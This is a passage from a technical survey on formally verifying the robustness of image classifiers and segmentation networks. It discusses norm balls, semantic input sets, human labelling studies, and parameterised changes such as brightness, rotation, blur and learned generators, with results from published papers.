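|---|---|---|
| none | unaltered | 0% |
| 0.3 | by program | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | by program | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

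A limit of 0.4 allows a black background pixel to rise to 0.4 and a white stroke to fall to 0.6. Someone can therefore fade one stroke until it barely stands out and sketch another in its place. At a limit of 0.5, no network could be robust around two digits with different labels, because a uniform grey image lies within 0.5 of every possible image.

One network came with a proof that it labels at least 87 percent of the test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on the 100 images their program had altered within that limit. It returned the original label for 96 percent of them, roughly as the proof suggested, but agreed with the human judges on only 63 percent (the paper's introduction gives 60). It agreed with the judges on 12 percent of the 50 handmade images. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label for all changes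 within the limit, including those that make that label wrong.

Training for robustness made this failure more common. Tramèr and colleagues looked at the images made with a limit of 0.4 that people had given a new label. An ordinary network agreed with the new label on 51 percent of them. Binary-ABS, a network with a reported robust accuracy of 60 percent at the same limit, agreed on 8 percent. Networks trained against larger changes did worse than those trained against smaller ones. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, but the resulting networks still did worse than the ordinary one.

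The same problem arises with photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examines CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The researchers attacked their most robust network, changing each pixel by at most 8 grey levels, a common limit, and showed people the images that fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that about 10 percent of attacked images no longer fit their original label. A network could therefore get a perfect robustness score on this benchmark only by mislabelling those images.

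#### Why no radius is right

Tramèr and colleagues define $\epsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest change that gives the image $x$ a different true label. If the limit $\epsilon$ is at most $\epsilon^*(x)$, the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$ can leave out larger changes that keep the true label. If $\epsilon$ exceeds $\epsilon^*(x)$, the ball can contain an image with a different true label. Both problems would disappear only if images with the same label were always closer to each other than to images with another label.

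Finding a distance with that property is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone with the distance and one labelled example of each class could classify a new image by finding the nearest example. Better distances can still reduce the errors. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal values of a trained network, correlates well with how noticeable people find an alteration.

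Robustness within norm balls also does not give a network human-like categories. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers trained to resist changes of up to 4 grey levels. They generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of the classifiers disagree, for example between "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, and the classifiers matched their choices 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time. The average had to be close to 50 percent, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers could match each answer. But a classifier with human-like categories would have scored well above the others, and none did. Seventeen other robust classifiers, not used to generate the images, agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3 percent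 of the time.

### Equivalence classes and the problem with closeness

One alternative is to define sameness by meaning from the start. Seshia and colleagues describe a property called semantic invariance. Someone divides the possible inputs into equivalence classes $X_1, X_2, X_3, \ldots$, and the network must give the same output for any two members of one class:

$$x, x' \in X_i \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x')$$

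Their example is a network that reports whether an image contains a car. Its answer should stay the same if the car moves or changes size, however far the pixels move. A segmentation network needs a different condition for such changes, because its mask should move with the car. Requiring constant output within a class works for changes that leave every object in place, such as dimming.

Dividing the inputs in this way requires a relation with three properties. Every image must be equivalent to itself, the order of the two images must not matter, and if $a$ is equivalent to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, then $a$ must be equivalent to $c$ (transitivity). Closeness has the first two properties but is not transitive.

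Suppose two images count as close if no pixel differs by more than 8 grey levels. A black image can be turned white by brightening every pixel 8 levels at a time. After 31 steps the pixels reach 248, and one more step of 7 makes the image white. Each image is close to the one before it, so a network that gives every close pair the same labels must give the black and white images the same labels. The same argument works for any two images, because each pixel can move from its old value to its new one in at most 32 steps. Such a network must therefore give every image the same labels.

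Seshia and colleagues avoid this result by defining global robustness to require only "similar" outputs for close inputs. Even then, "similar" must be defined carefully. Suppose two masks count as similar if at most 1 percent of their pixels differ. Over 32 steps, these differences can add up to at most 32 percent, so no two images could receive masks that differ in more than 32 percent of their pixels. The network could never, for example, label one image entirely as road and another entirely as building.

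Changes defined by meaning have the same difficulty when their size is limited. Rotating a handwritten 6 by 5 degrees leaves it a 6, but 36 such rotations turn it into a 9. Repeated dimming turns any scene black. A rule such as "rotations of up to 5 degrees mean the same" therefore doesn't divide all images into equivalence classes.

#### Restricting the claim to chosen images

Local robustness makes the claim only within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each selected image, such as those in a test set, so the chain stops at the edge of each ball. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) shows that if a network is robust within $\epsilon$ of two images and gives them different labels, the images must be more than $2\epsilon$ apart, since otherwise their balls would share an image that needs both labels. The proof covers nothing outside the balls, and as the MNIST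 distances show, it may cover none of the images the network is later given.

#### Allowing the network to give no answer

Leino and colleagues also define a global property that a useful network can meet. They add a "no answer" class, written $\bot$, and require that no two images within $\epsilon$ of each other receive different labels unless at least one of them receives $\bot$. For a network that only has to tell dark pixels from bright ones, with $\epsilon$ equal to 8 grey levels, the following division works:

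| Grey level | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 123 | dark |
| 124 to 131 | no answer |
| 132 to 255 | bright |

The closest dark and bright pixels are 9 levels apart, so no close pair receives conflicting labels. The chain from black to white still exists, but it now passes through the middle band, where the network assigns no label.

To build this into a real network, they bound how fast each output can change. Let $y_i$ be the score of class $i$, let $j$ be the leading class, and let $K_i$ be the largest possible change in score $i$ per unit of distance. The extra class receives the score

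$$y_\bot = \max_{i \ne j}\,\{\,y_i + (K_i + K_j)\,\epsilon\,\}$$

Within a distance $\epsilon$, the leading score can fall by at most $K_j\epsilon$ and a rival can rise by at most $K_i\epsilon$. If $y_j$ is greater than $y_\bot$, no rival can overtake it; otherwise the network returns "no answer". Using $\epsilon/2$ in this formula is enough to guarantee the global property for $\epsilon$.

A network that never answers would also meet the requirement, so a proof of it means little unless we also know what share of ordinary images the network answers. On MNIST, Leino and colleagues obtained correct labels that were provably robust to changes of up to 1.58 in the 2-norm for 63 percent of the images.

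The extra class solves the chain problem but not the problem of a wrong radius. If a handwritten 3 and a 5 lie within $\epsilon$ of each other, the network cannot label both correctly. It must either abstain on at least one of them or give both the same label, and giving both the same label is the failure that Tramèr and colleagues found.

### Taking the input set from the network

The methods so far define the input set from the images themselves. Geng, Le and colleagues instead define it by which neurons in the network are active. Many networks consist of neurons that output zero unless their input is positive, so each neuron is either active or inactive for a given image. Images of the same class often share much of this pattern of active and inactive neurons, even when their pixel values differ greatly.

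A small example network in their paper has six neurons and sorts points on a plane into two groups. Eight of the ten points in one group produce the states (+, −, −, +, −, +), where + means active. The other two produce (+, +, −, +, −, +). Only the second neuron varies, so the pattern for the group leaves it free and fixes the other five.

For real data, they run all training images of a class through the network and measure the share that activates each neuron. The pattern includes a neuron as active if this share is at least $\delta$, and as inactive if it is at most $1 - \delta$. The input set consists of every possible image that produces the pattern, with no limit on distance. A verifier then tries to prove that all of them receive the intended label. Fixing the neurons' states also simplifies this proof, because the verifier doesn't have to check both states of those neurons.

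Lowering $\delta$ adds neurons to the pattern, which makes the input set smaller. For the digit 1, the numbers of test images that follow the pattern were:

| $\delta$ | Images of 1 (out of 1,135) | Images of other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

At $\delta = 0.99$, the verifier proved that every input with this pattern receives the label 1. The paper's abstract gives 84 percent as a result for MNIST, but that figure covers only this digit. Across all ten digits, 78 percent of the test images follow the pattern for their own digit at this setting.

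Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, enlarged these input sets by removing neurons that the proof did not need. Their basic method drops one neuron at a time, runs the verifier again, and restores the neuron if the proof fails. For the digit 1, this reduced the pattern from 745 neurons to 491 and raised the share of test images covered from 70 to 99 percent. The 70 percent is lower than the 84 percent in the earlier paper, although the method and setting appear to be the same. Coverage rose from 72 to 99 percent for the digit 0 and from 75 to 97 percent for the digit 4. The method needed more than 700 runs of the verifier for each digit. A faster version that drops random groups of neurons needed about 30 runs and covered around 93 percent. Verification was not feasible for VGG-19, a much larger network for photographs.

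#### Can a network help to define its own correctness?

The obvious objection is that the network now helps set the standard for judging it. If it has learned to treat lampposts and pedestrians alike, both may produce the "pedestrian" pattern, and a proof that everything with this pattern is labelled "pedestrian" would still succeed. In the extreme case, the input set would be "all images that the network labels as pedestrians", and the claim would be true of any network.

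In their 2022 paper, Geng, Le and colleagues took seven MNIST cases from the verification competition in which the norm ball was known to contain a counterexample. When they restricted each ball to images that also follow the pattern for the correct digit, with $\delta = 0.99$, the verifier proved all seven. The network was the same, but the restricted input sets excluded the counterexamples.

The annotations provide some independent check on the patterns. At $\delta = 0.99$, for example, four test images annotated as other digits follow the pattern for the digit 2. If a verifier proved that pattern, the proof would guarantee that the network labels all four as 2. The paper shows several images of this kind and suggests that their annotations are wrong. That may be true of some, but the network's pattern cannot show whether an annotation is wrong.

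Both papers defend the approach by arguing that nobody has a better definition. Defining by hand which images show a 1 would be no easier than programming the recognition task itself. The 2024 paper calls this a "chicken-egg problem" because people use machine learning when they cannot define the task precisely, but verification needs a precise definition. It argues that specifications must therefore be learned too, and that a norm ball around a training image is already a learned specification, though an extremely overfitted one.

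This is a good argument for using patterns to find candidate input sets, but the images in each set still need an independent check that they belong together. The sets also depend on the network, so retraining changes them, and two networks verified against their own patterns have not passed the same test. A proved pattern can still serve as a certificate at run time. If a new image follows the pattern, the network gives it the label covered by the proof, and checking this takes a single run of the network.

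### Checking an input set with people

Any rule for "same meaning" rests on human judgement, so it makes sense to collect that judgement systematically. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) used it to set limits on how much an image may change. About 2,000 people tried to recognise cars in images with one of eight changes, including frost, blur and altered brightness. From their answers, Hu and colleagues estimated how strong each change can become before it affects human performance.

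They measured strength on a scale based on an existing estimate of image quality, where 0 means no visible loss. For frost, a network's accuracy should not fall if the visual change is at most 0.84. They used these ranges for testing. For a proof, an engineer would have to convert them into limits on the frost itself, but the same amount of frost can affect images differently.

For an input set that someone has already proposed, the studies in this section suggest the following procedure:

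1. Choose the hardest images in the set. Random members are mostly harmless, so include the strongest changes allowed, images that an attack found, and images that a person edited to change their meaning. In the MNIST study, editing by hand changed the label in 88 percent of cases at the larger limit, against 37 percent for the program.
2. Mix in unaltered images, as Tramèr and colleagues did. These show how often people disagree when there has been no change.
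3. Ask what the image shows, without displaying the original beside it. Otherwise people may report that they notice a difference, which is a separate question. Offer "can't tell" as an answer, because an alteration can also make an image unrecognisable.
4. Collect several judgements per image and control their quality. Reznik and colleagues collected ten, added five images with an obvious answer, and repeated 30 images to see whether people were consistent. They fixed the rules for excluding participants in a pilot study.
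5. Decide in advance what counts as a changed label, such as agreement on a new label by seven judges out of ten. If any image fails, tighten the limits and repeat the test with new images.

The result is still weaker than the proof it supports. If none of 300 randomly drawn images fails, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of images drawn the same way would fail. But the proof covers every image in the set, including rare ones that a sample is likely to miss. The deliberately difficult images help find such cases but can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

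#### When people have to redraw a mask

Hu and colleagues also define their requirements for segmentation, with IoU as the score, but they tested only classification. In segmentation, the judge has to draw a mask instead of choosing a label. This takes much longer, so a study can include fewer images. With 30 images and no failures, the bound above rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent.

Two people also rarely draw exactly the same outline. Suppose one labeller marks a pedestrian as 10 by 40 pixels and another draws the outline one pixel further out on every side, making it 12 by 42. They agree about what is in the scene, but the IoU of their masks is 400/504, or 0.79. For a car of 100 by 60 pixels, the same disagreement gives an IoU of 0.95. Under a fixed IoU threshold of 0.9, this would count as a change of meaning for the pedestrian but not for the car, although neither image has changed.

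A fairer test compares how much labels of the original differ from labels of the altured image with how much people differ when they label the same original. Different people should label the two versions, so that nobody copies an outline from memory. The rule of seven judges out of ten can then apply to each pixel, so that a pixel has changed its meaning if at least seven labellers agree on its class in the original and at least seven agree on a different class in the altered image. If the alteration moves the scene, the original masks must move with it before the comparison.

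Pixels without such agreement in the original have no settled label to preserve. They will mostly lie along borders, and an engineer could leave them out of the output property, much as Cheng and colleagues ignore certain errors at the edges of objects. But a distant pole may be only two pixels wide, and small differences between outlines could leave none of its pixels with seven matching labels. The pole could then vanish from the altered image without any pixel counting as changed. Labellers should therefore also report whether each thin or small object is still there and what it is.

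## Describing image changes so that a verifier can cover them

After people agree that a change such as dimming preserves an image's meaning, they still have to define the change as a set of images that a verifier can cover. The usual way is to write each altered image as a function of one or more adjustable numbers, called parameters. The input set then contains every image that the function produces while the parameters stay within stated limits.

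### Adding weighted images

The simplest function adds fixed images to the original, each multiplied by a weight:

$$x(\alpha) = x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i v_i, \qquad l_i \le \alpha_i \le u_i$$

The fixed images $v_i$ are often called noise images, and each weight $\alpha_i$ can take any value between its two limits. A norm ball that limits the largest change to any pixel belongs to this family. It has one noise image for each pixel value, with a 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else, and every weight lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. Dimming needs only one noise image and one weight.

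An image can be dimmed by subtracting $\alpha$ from every pixel, which uses a noise image that is $-1$ everywhere, or by multiplying every pixel by $1-\alpha$, which uses $-x_0$ as the noise image. Suppose an image has a bright pixel of 0.6 and a dark one of 0.1, and is dimmed until the bright pixel reaches 0.5. Subtraction takes the dark pixel to 0, but multiplication takes it only to 0.083. The two methods produce different sets of images, so a proof for one does not cover the other.

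Subtraction can also produce negative brightness values, which are invalid. Subtracting 0.2 would turn the dark pixel into −0.1. An engineer can cap $\alpha$ at the value of the darkest pixel, but then an image with a single black pixel cannot be dimmed at all. Replacing negative values with zero instead puts a kink in the function, so it is no longer linear.

### What a norm ball proves about brightness

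A uniform brightness shift of up to 0.1 changes no pixel by more than 0.1, and cutting values off at black or white can only make the change smaller. Every shifted image therefore lies inside the norm ball with $\epsilon = 0.1$, so proving the property for the whole ball also proves it for the shift.

The converse does not hold, so a failed proof for the ball leaves the question about brightness open. Suppose a network outputs whether the first of two pixels is brighter than the second, and the image is (0.6, 0.5). A uniform shift of up to 0.1 changes both pixels equally, so the difference stays at 0.1 and the answer does not change. But the ball with $\epsilon = 0.1$ also contains (0.5, 0.6), where the answer is the opposite. Even a ball of radius 0.05 contains a tie, at (0.55, 0.55).

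### Putting the change inside the network

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, measured how much this difference matters on trained networks. Their tool, Semantify-NN, adds layers in front of a network that turn parameters into pixels. It works as follows:

1. Write the change as a function $g(x, \epsilon_1, \ldots, \epsilon_k)$ of the image and the parameters.
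2. Fix the image, so that only the parameters can vary. Call the result $g_x$.
3. Build $g_x$ from operations that verifiers already handle, mainly the ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.
4. Join it to the network $f$, giving $f^{\text{sem}}(\epsilon) = f(g_x(\epsilon))$.
5. Run an ordinary norm-ball verifier on $f^{\text{sem}}$, with the ball around $\epsilon = 0$.

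The ball now limits the parameters instead of the pixels. For brightness alone it is an interval, however many pixels the image has.

Brightness and contrast together need two parameters, $\epsilon_b$ and $\epsilon_c$. Writing $\sigma_i(z)$ for $\text{ReLU}(z - i)$, the new value of a pixel $x$ is

$$g(x, \epsilon_b, \epsilon_c) = \sigma_0\big((1+\epsilon_c)x + \epsilon_b\big) - \sigma_1\big((1+\epsilon_c)x + \epsilon_b\big)$$

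The first term removes values below 0, and the second removes the excess above 1. If a pixel of 0.9 receives 10 percent more contrast and 0.05 more brightness, the expression in brackets is 1.04. The two terms are then 1.04 and 0.04, and their difference is 1, or full white. A verifier for ReLU networks can handle the kinks in this formula because those networks already contain many of the same kind.

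Hue, the position of a colour on the colour wheel, looks less promising because turning the wheel changes red, green and blue in different ways. But each of the three values consists of straight pieces. With the wheel scaled from 0 to 6, the red share of a fully saturated colour at position $h$ is

$$\phi_R(h) = 1 - \sigma_1(h) + \sigma_2(h) + \sigma_4(h) - \sigma_5(h)$$

The red value stays at 1 from red to yellow, falls to 0 by green, and rises again between blue and magenta. The green and blue values have similar formulas. Turning a pure red pixel by 30 degrees makes it orange and changes its green value from 0 to 0.5. A norm ball would need $\epsilon = 0.5$ to include this change, and at that size the balls around all images contain the same uniform grey image.

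#### The measured gain

For comparison, Mohapatra and colleagues converted each change into pixel ranges. They computed the lowest and highest value that each pixel could reach, then ran the same kind of verifier on norm balls. One version used a single limit for all pixels, and another gave each pixel its own. These are the average results for a fully connected CIFAR-10 classifier with six layers:

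| Change | Norm ball, one limit | Norm ball, limit per pixel | Added layer | Added layer and splitting | Smallest failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (scale of 0 to 6) | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Saturation (0 to 1) | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness (0 to 1) | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

The proved range for hue grows from 0.2 degrees with the single-limit ball to 21 degrees with the added layer and 58 degrees with splitting. The last column comes from a search over a grid of values, so the true limit lies between the values in the last two columns.

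The paper is inconsistent about the size of the gain, which is two to three orders of magnitude without splitting in the introduction but 4 to 50 times in the discussion. Across all the networks and colour changes it reports, the range proved with the added layer alone is about 40 to 110 times the range proved with the single-limit ball, and about 8 to 47 times the range proved with separate limits. These averages come from 200 test images, each with a random wrong label as the attacker's target.

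The added layer helps when the verifier uses linear bounds, which keep track of how all the pixels depend on the same parameter, or when it splits the parameter's range into small intervals and proves robustness on each one. Without this splitting, interval bound propagation would reduce the layer's output to a separate range for each pixel, which is the per-pixel norm ball again.

Splitting works well here because there are so few parameters, but testing many values can't replace it. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that a network that passes at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees could still fail between the two. The engineer can run the network on every case only when the changes are discrete, such as shifting an image by whole pixels.

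### Rotating an image

A rotated pixel grid does not line up with the original grid, so the point in the original image that the rotation moves to a new pixel usually falls between four old pixels. Bilinear interpolation, the common method, sets the new pixel's colour to an average of these four, giving nearer pixels more weight. As the angle grows, the point moves across the original image and the new pixel's value follows a curve.

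These curves are hard to enclose between straight lines. Without splitting the range of angles, Semantify-NN proved a traffic-sign network robust to rotations of only up to 0.04 degrees on average. With the range split into half-degree intervals, and each interval into 100 parts, the average rose to 31.5 degrees. The grid search found failures at an average of 33.4 degrees.

A second reason to use small intervals is that a verifier based on linear bounds can succeed in one pass only if the property also holds for every average of the images in the set, as Mohapatra and colleagues prove. If one image shows a pole in column 3 and another in column 5, their average shows two faint poles. For rotations, such averages can even belong to a different class, in which case no correct network could be verified over the whole range in one pass.

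#### Lines that are sure to enclose the curve

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, found tighter lines with a method called DeepG. They follow one pixel of a handwritten digit as the angle $\phi$ goes from 0 to 45 degrees, or about 0.785 radians. The lower line takes three steps:

1. *Sample.* At angles of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line that stays at or below these five values is $1.07 - 0.9\phi$.
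2. *Bound the error.* Between the samples, the line may lie above the curve. Within any interval, this error cannot exceed its value at the centre plus half the interval's width times the steepest possible slope. The method keeps splitting the interval with the highest bound until it knows the largest error to within 0.02. Here it finds 0.08.
3. *Correct.* Lowering the line by 0.08 and by the tolerance of 0.02 gives $0.97 - 0.9\phi$, which lies below the curve at every angle.

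The same steps in reverse give a second line above the curve. With sampling alone, the input set would miss some rotated images, and a proof based on it would be unsound. The correction in the third step prevents this, and the verifier then receives one pair of lines for each pixel.

Balunović and colleagues compared these lines with interval bounds, using networks that they had trained to resist both the change in question and pixel noise. The figures are percentages of images that the network classified correctly to begin with:

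| Images and change | Random search found a failure | Proved with intervals | Proved with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, rotation up to 30° | 0.0 | 7.1 | 87.8 |
| Handwritten digits, shift up to 2 pixels each way | 1.0 | 0.0 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8 | 28.4 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shearing up to 2% | 5.6 | 0.0 | 54.2 |

In the last row, about 40 percent of the images have neither a proof nor a known failure. Proofs for a larger network with 558,000 neurons took 1,652 seconds per image on average. Almost all of that time was spent in the verifier, as computing the lines took about 25 seconds.

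Later work has improved the linear bounds. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses bounds made of several straight pieces. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) refine both the linear bounds and the search for the largest error, and run both on graphics processors. Their open-source tool, Super-DeepG, is more precise and faster than the earlier methods.

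#### One name, several input sets

Two proofs about "rotation" or "shifts" can cover different images. Bilinear interpolation and Semantify-NN both average nearby pixels, but they weight them differently. If a new pixel falls midway between two columns and a quarter of the way down from a white row to a black one, bilinear interpolation gives it a value of 0.75, and the formula in Semantify-NN gives 0.82. For shifts, Mohapatra and colleagues move the image by whole pixels only, so "up to 2 pixels each way" would mean 25 images. The set that Balunović and colleagues use also includes all the fractional shifts in between, which blur the image slightly. A specification therefore has to state the interpolation rule along with the angle or distance.

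Interpolation also affects proofs at run time. A norm-ball proof around the received image can also cover the unaltered original, but that argument fails for rotation, because rotating an image by 5 degrees and then back interpolates twice and does not restore the original. The original may therefore not be among the rotations of the received image.

### Blurring and sharpening

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours according to a small grid of weights called a kernel. The kernel that leaves an image unchanged has a 1 in the centre and zeros around it. A horizontal motion blur three pixels wide has one third in each cell of the middle row. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, connect the two with a strength $z$ between 0 and 1. The kernel is $K = Az + B$, where $B$ is the unchanged kernel and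 $A$ is the difference between the full blur and $B$. Applying a kernel is a linear operation, so

$$I * K = (I * A)\,z + I * B$$

where $*$ means applying the kernel to the image $I$. The right-hand side is a fixed image plus one weighted image, just as with dimming. The engineer computes both images once and stores them in a layer in front of the network, and the verifier then has to cover only the number $z$. Sharpening works the same way with another kernel.

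Suppose an image shows a white pole, one pixel wide, on a black background. At strength $z$, the pole's column has the value $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}z$ and the columns on either side have $\tfrac{1}{3}z$. An earlier method by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed covers every possible kernel of a given size by letting each pixel vary separately between the lowest and highest values in its neighbourhood. Each pixel in these three columns can then take any value from 0 to 1, so the set includes an image with no pole and one with a pole three times as wide.

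Brückner and Lomuscio tried both methods on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, using 50 photographs that it classified correctly. With the wider set, the verifier found a counterexample for every photograph. With a uniform blur at full strength, it proved robustness for 32 of the 50 when the blur was three pixels wide and for 10 when it was nine pixels wide. With sharpening using the larger kernel, it proved robustness for 40. It found counterexamples in all the remaining cases.

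The direction of the blur also mattered. For 45 handwritten digits and a motion blur nine pixels long, the verifier proved 36 cases with the blur at 90 degrees and 13 at 135 degrees. A specification that includes only the term "motion blur" would hide this difference.

The strength $z$ sets how much of the fully blurred image is mixed with the sharp one, but does not change the length of the blur. At $z = 0.5$, a nine-pixel blur is an even mixture of the two images. A camera that moved half as far would instead produce a blur about five pixels long, with none of the sharp image mixed in. An engineer therefore has to verify a separate kernel for each blur length. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* goes beyond fixed kernels and covers a continuous range of spatial distortions together with independent pixel noise.

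### From photographs to scenes

All the changes so far start from a photograph and apply a formula to it. No short formula can make a pedestrian turn around or move a parked car. In the definition of semantic robustness proposed by Seshia and colleagues, the parameters describe the scene itself:

$$\forall s, s', x, x'.\;\; \big[\,s \approx_S s' \,\wedge\, R(s) = x \,\wedge\, R(s') = x'\,\big] \Rightarrow f(x) \approx f(x')$$

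Here $s$ and $s'$ are descriptions of scenes, such as the positions of vehicles and the shape of the road. The rendering function $R$ turns each description into an image. If the scenes are similar, written $\approx_S$, the network's outputs must be similar too. The formula does not use pixel distance. Seshia and colleagues do not specify either kind of similarity, because they think describing and rendering scenes still needs much work.

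The formula compares two outputs, so a network that misses the pedestrian in both scenes satisfies it. But the scene description $s$ includes the pedestrian's position, so a renderer can produce both the image and its true mask from $s$. A specification can then require the correct output for every scene. This is the error-region definition, which verifiers can rarely use with photographs.

A verifier can prove such a property only if it can analyze $R$. Ordinary rendering software is far too complicated for today's verifiers, so researchers have trained neural networks to replace it.

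#### Generate and Verify

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, did this for a network that estimates a vehicle's distance from a lane marker. The distance $d$ and angle $\theta$ between the vehicle and the marker describe the scene. The researchers collected 10,000 images in a driving simulator, cropped them and reduced them to 16 by 16 pixels in black and white. They then trained a small decoder network $G$ to generate the image for each pair $(d, \theta)$.

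If $P$ is the network under test, the property is that its estimate is always within 25 centimetres of the truth:

$$\forall (d, \theta) \in B:\; |P(G(d,\theta)) - d| < 0.25$$

They divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and verified each cell $B$ separately. The verifier proved the property in 218 cells (55 percent), found a counterexample in 56 (14 percent) and reached no conclusion in 126 (32 percent). The run took about 208 hours. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so it directly describes a situation in which the network fails, such as when the vehicle is close to the line and turned one way.

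A second experiment added lines with gaps. Gap width had no parameter of its own, so the decoder learned a third one for it from the images. Even with a looser limit of 50 centimetres, the share of proved cells dropped to 37 percent.

Serrano and colleagues describe the result as correctness "modulo the learned decoder". Their decoder's images had an average similarity of 0.823 with the simulator's, where 1 means identical. The simulator's images are themselves a substitute for camera images.

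#### Learning a change from examples

A generator can also start from a photograph and learn how a disturbance alters it. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, trained generators on pairs of clean and altered images. The input set for an image $x$ is

$$S(x) = \{\,G(x,\, \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) : \lVert z \rVert \le \delta\,\}$$

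The list of numbers $z$ controls how the generator $G$ alters the image. Two other networks, $\mu$ and $\sigma$, set the starting point and the scale for each image. As in Semantify-NN, the verifier works on the generator and the classifier joined together.

Most image generators end in an S-shaped function, which verifiers enclose between straight lines. If a proof fails, the method checks whether the counterexample could occur with the true curve. If it couldn't, the method adds a bound that excludes the counterexample and tries the proof again. In a test with one pair of networks and added fog, this raised the average provable $\delta$ from 0.273 to 0.287.

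They then tested ordinary classifiers on 100 correctly classified images for each type of change:

| Images and learned change | Proved at $\delta = 0.1$ | at $\delta = 0.2$ | at $\delta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These rows can't be compared, because $\delta$ has no physical unit. The network $\sigma$ scales it differently for each image, and every generator has its own scale. A proof at $\delta = 0.1$ for fog does not correspond to a particular visibility in metres. Software also added the effects to the altered training images, so the "real-world" fog in this experiment is artificial.

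### If the generator is wrong

A generator can go wrong in several ways, and each one affects proofs and counterexamples differently:

| Fault in the generator | Effect on a proof | Effect on a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Real images are missing | The proof does not cover them | None |
| Some images could never occur | The proof covers more than necessary | The failure may not matter |
| An image does not match its parameters or label | The proof may require a wrong answer | The network may be right |

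The last fault is easy to overlook. If the decoder draws the line as it would look from 2 metres when the distance parameter is 1 metre, a network can pass only by giving the wrong distance for that picture.

Wu and colleagues call the dependence on the generator an obvious limitation. They reply that if verification fails, someone can look at the counterexample and decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A fault in the generator shows where it needs more training data. If verification succeeds, they argue, the generator represents a large class of inputs on which the classifier is known to be robust.

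The first part is convincing, particularly when the parameters describe a scene, because an engineer can set up the same distance and angle in the simulator and see whether the network fails there too. The second part is true but doesn't solve the more dangerous case, in which the proof succeeds. A successful proof produces no image to inspect, so an engineer gets no warning about the real images that the generator misses.

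Wu and colleagues cite a theoretical result for generators that have been trained well enough. With high probability, some $z$ of limited size brings the generated image within a small distance $\beta$ of the real altered image. The classifier could still fail on the real image, because the two images may differ slightly. An engineer could close this gap by adding a norm ball of radius $\beta$ around every generated image, but this would make the proof much harder. The engineer could check whether the chosen $\beta$ is realistic by measuring the distances on real image pairs that the generator has not seen.

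The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents the same verification work after chapters on training networks with learned models of natural variation. In tests by Wu and colleagues, one such training method raised the share of handwritten digits proved robust at $\delta = 0.1$ from 62.4 to 86.6 percent. This is a real improvement within the specification, but if the same generator supplies both the training images and the input set, both leave out the images it cannot produce, and the higher figure is no evidence of robustness to those.

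A verifier can also use limits that enclose a generator's output instead of reasoning about it exactly. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, study a system that compresses an image, sends it by radio, reconstructs it and classifies it. A trained generator produces the attacker's radio noise. They compute limits that contain everything the generator can produce, then combine the blur of the input image, the noise and the system's three networks into one property. A proof covers all noise within the limits, including noise the generator would never produce. They proved 263 of 600 such properties.

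### Moving the reference mask

The geometric studies above all verify classifiers, where a rotated or shifted image should keep its label. For segmentation, the correct mask moves with the scene. If $T$ is the change and $N$ the network, a proof that requires

$$N(T(x)) = N(x)$$

is right for dimming. For a shift or a rotation, the property has to be

$$N(T(x)) = T(N(x))$$

which means that segmenting the moved image must give the moved mask. To measure accuracy instead of stability, one replaces $N(x)$ on the right with the annotation.

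Suppose an object covers 10 by 10 pixels and the image shifts sideways by 2 pixels. A perfect network also moves the object in its mask by 2 pixels. If the reference mask stays where it was, the predicted and reference squares share 80 pixels and together cover 120, so the perfect network's IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. A faulty network that leaves the object in its old position would score 1. If the reference mask moves with the image, the perfect network scores 1 and the faulty one scores 0.67.

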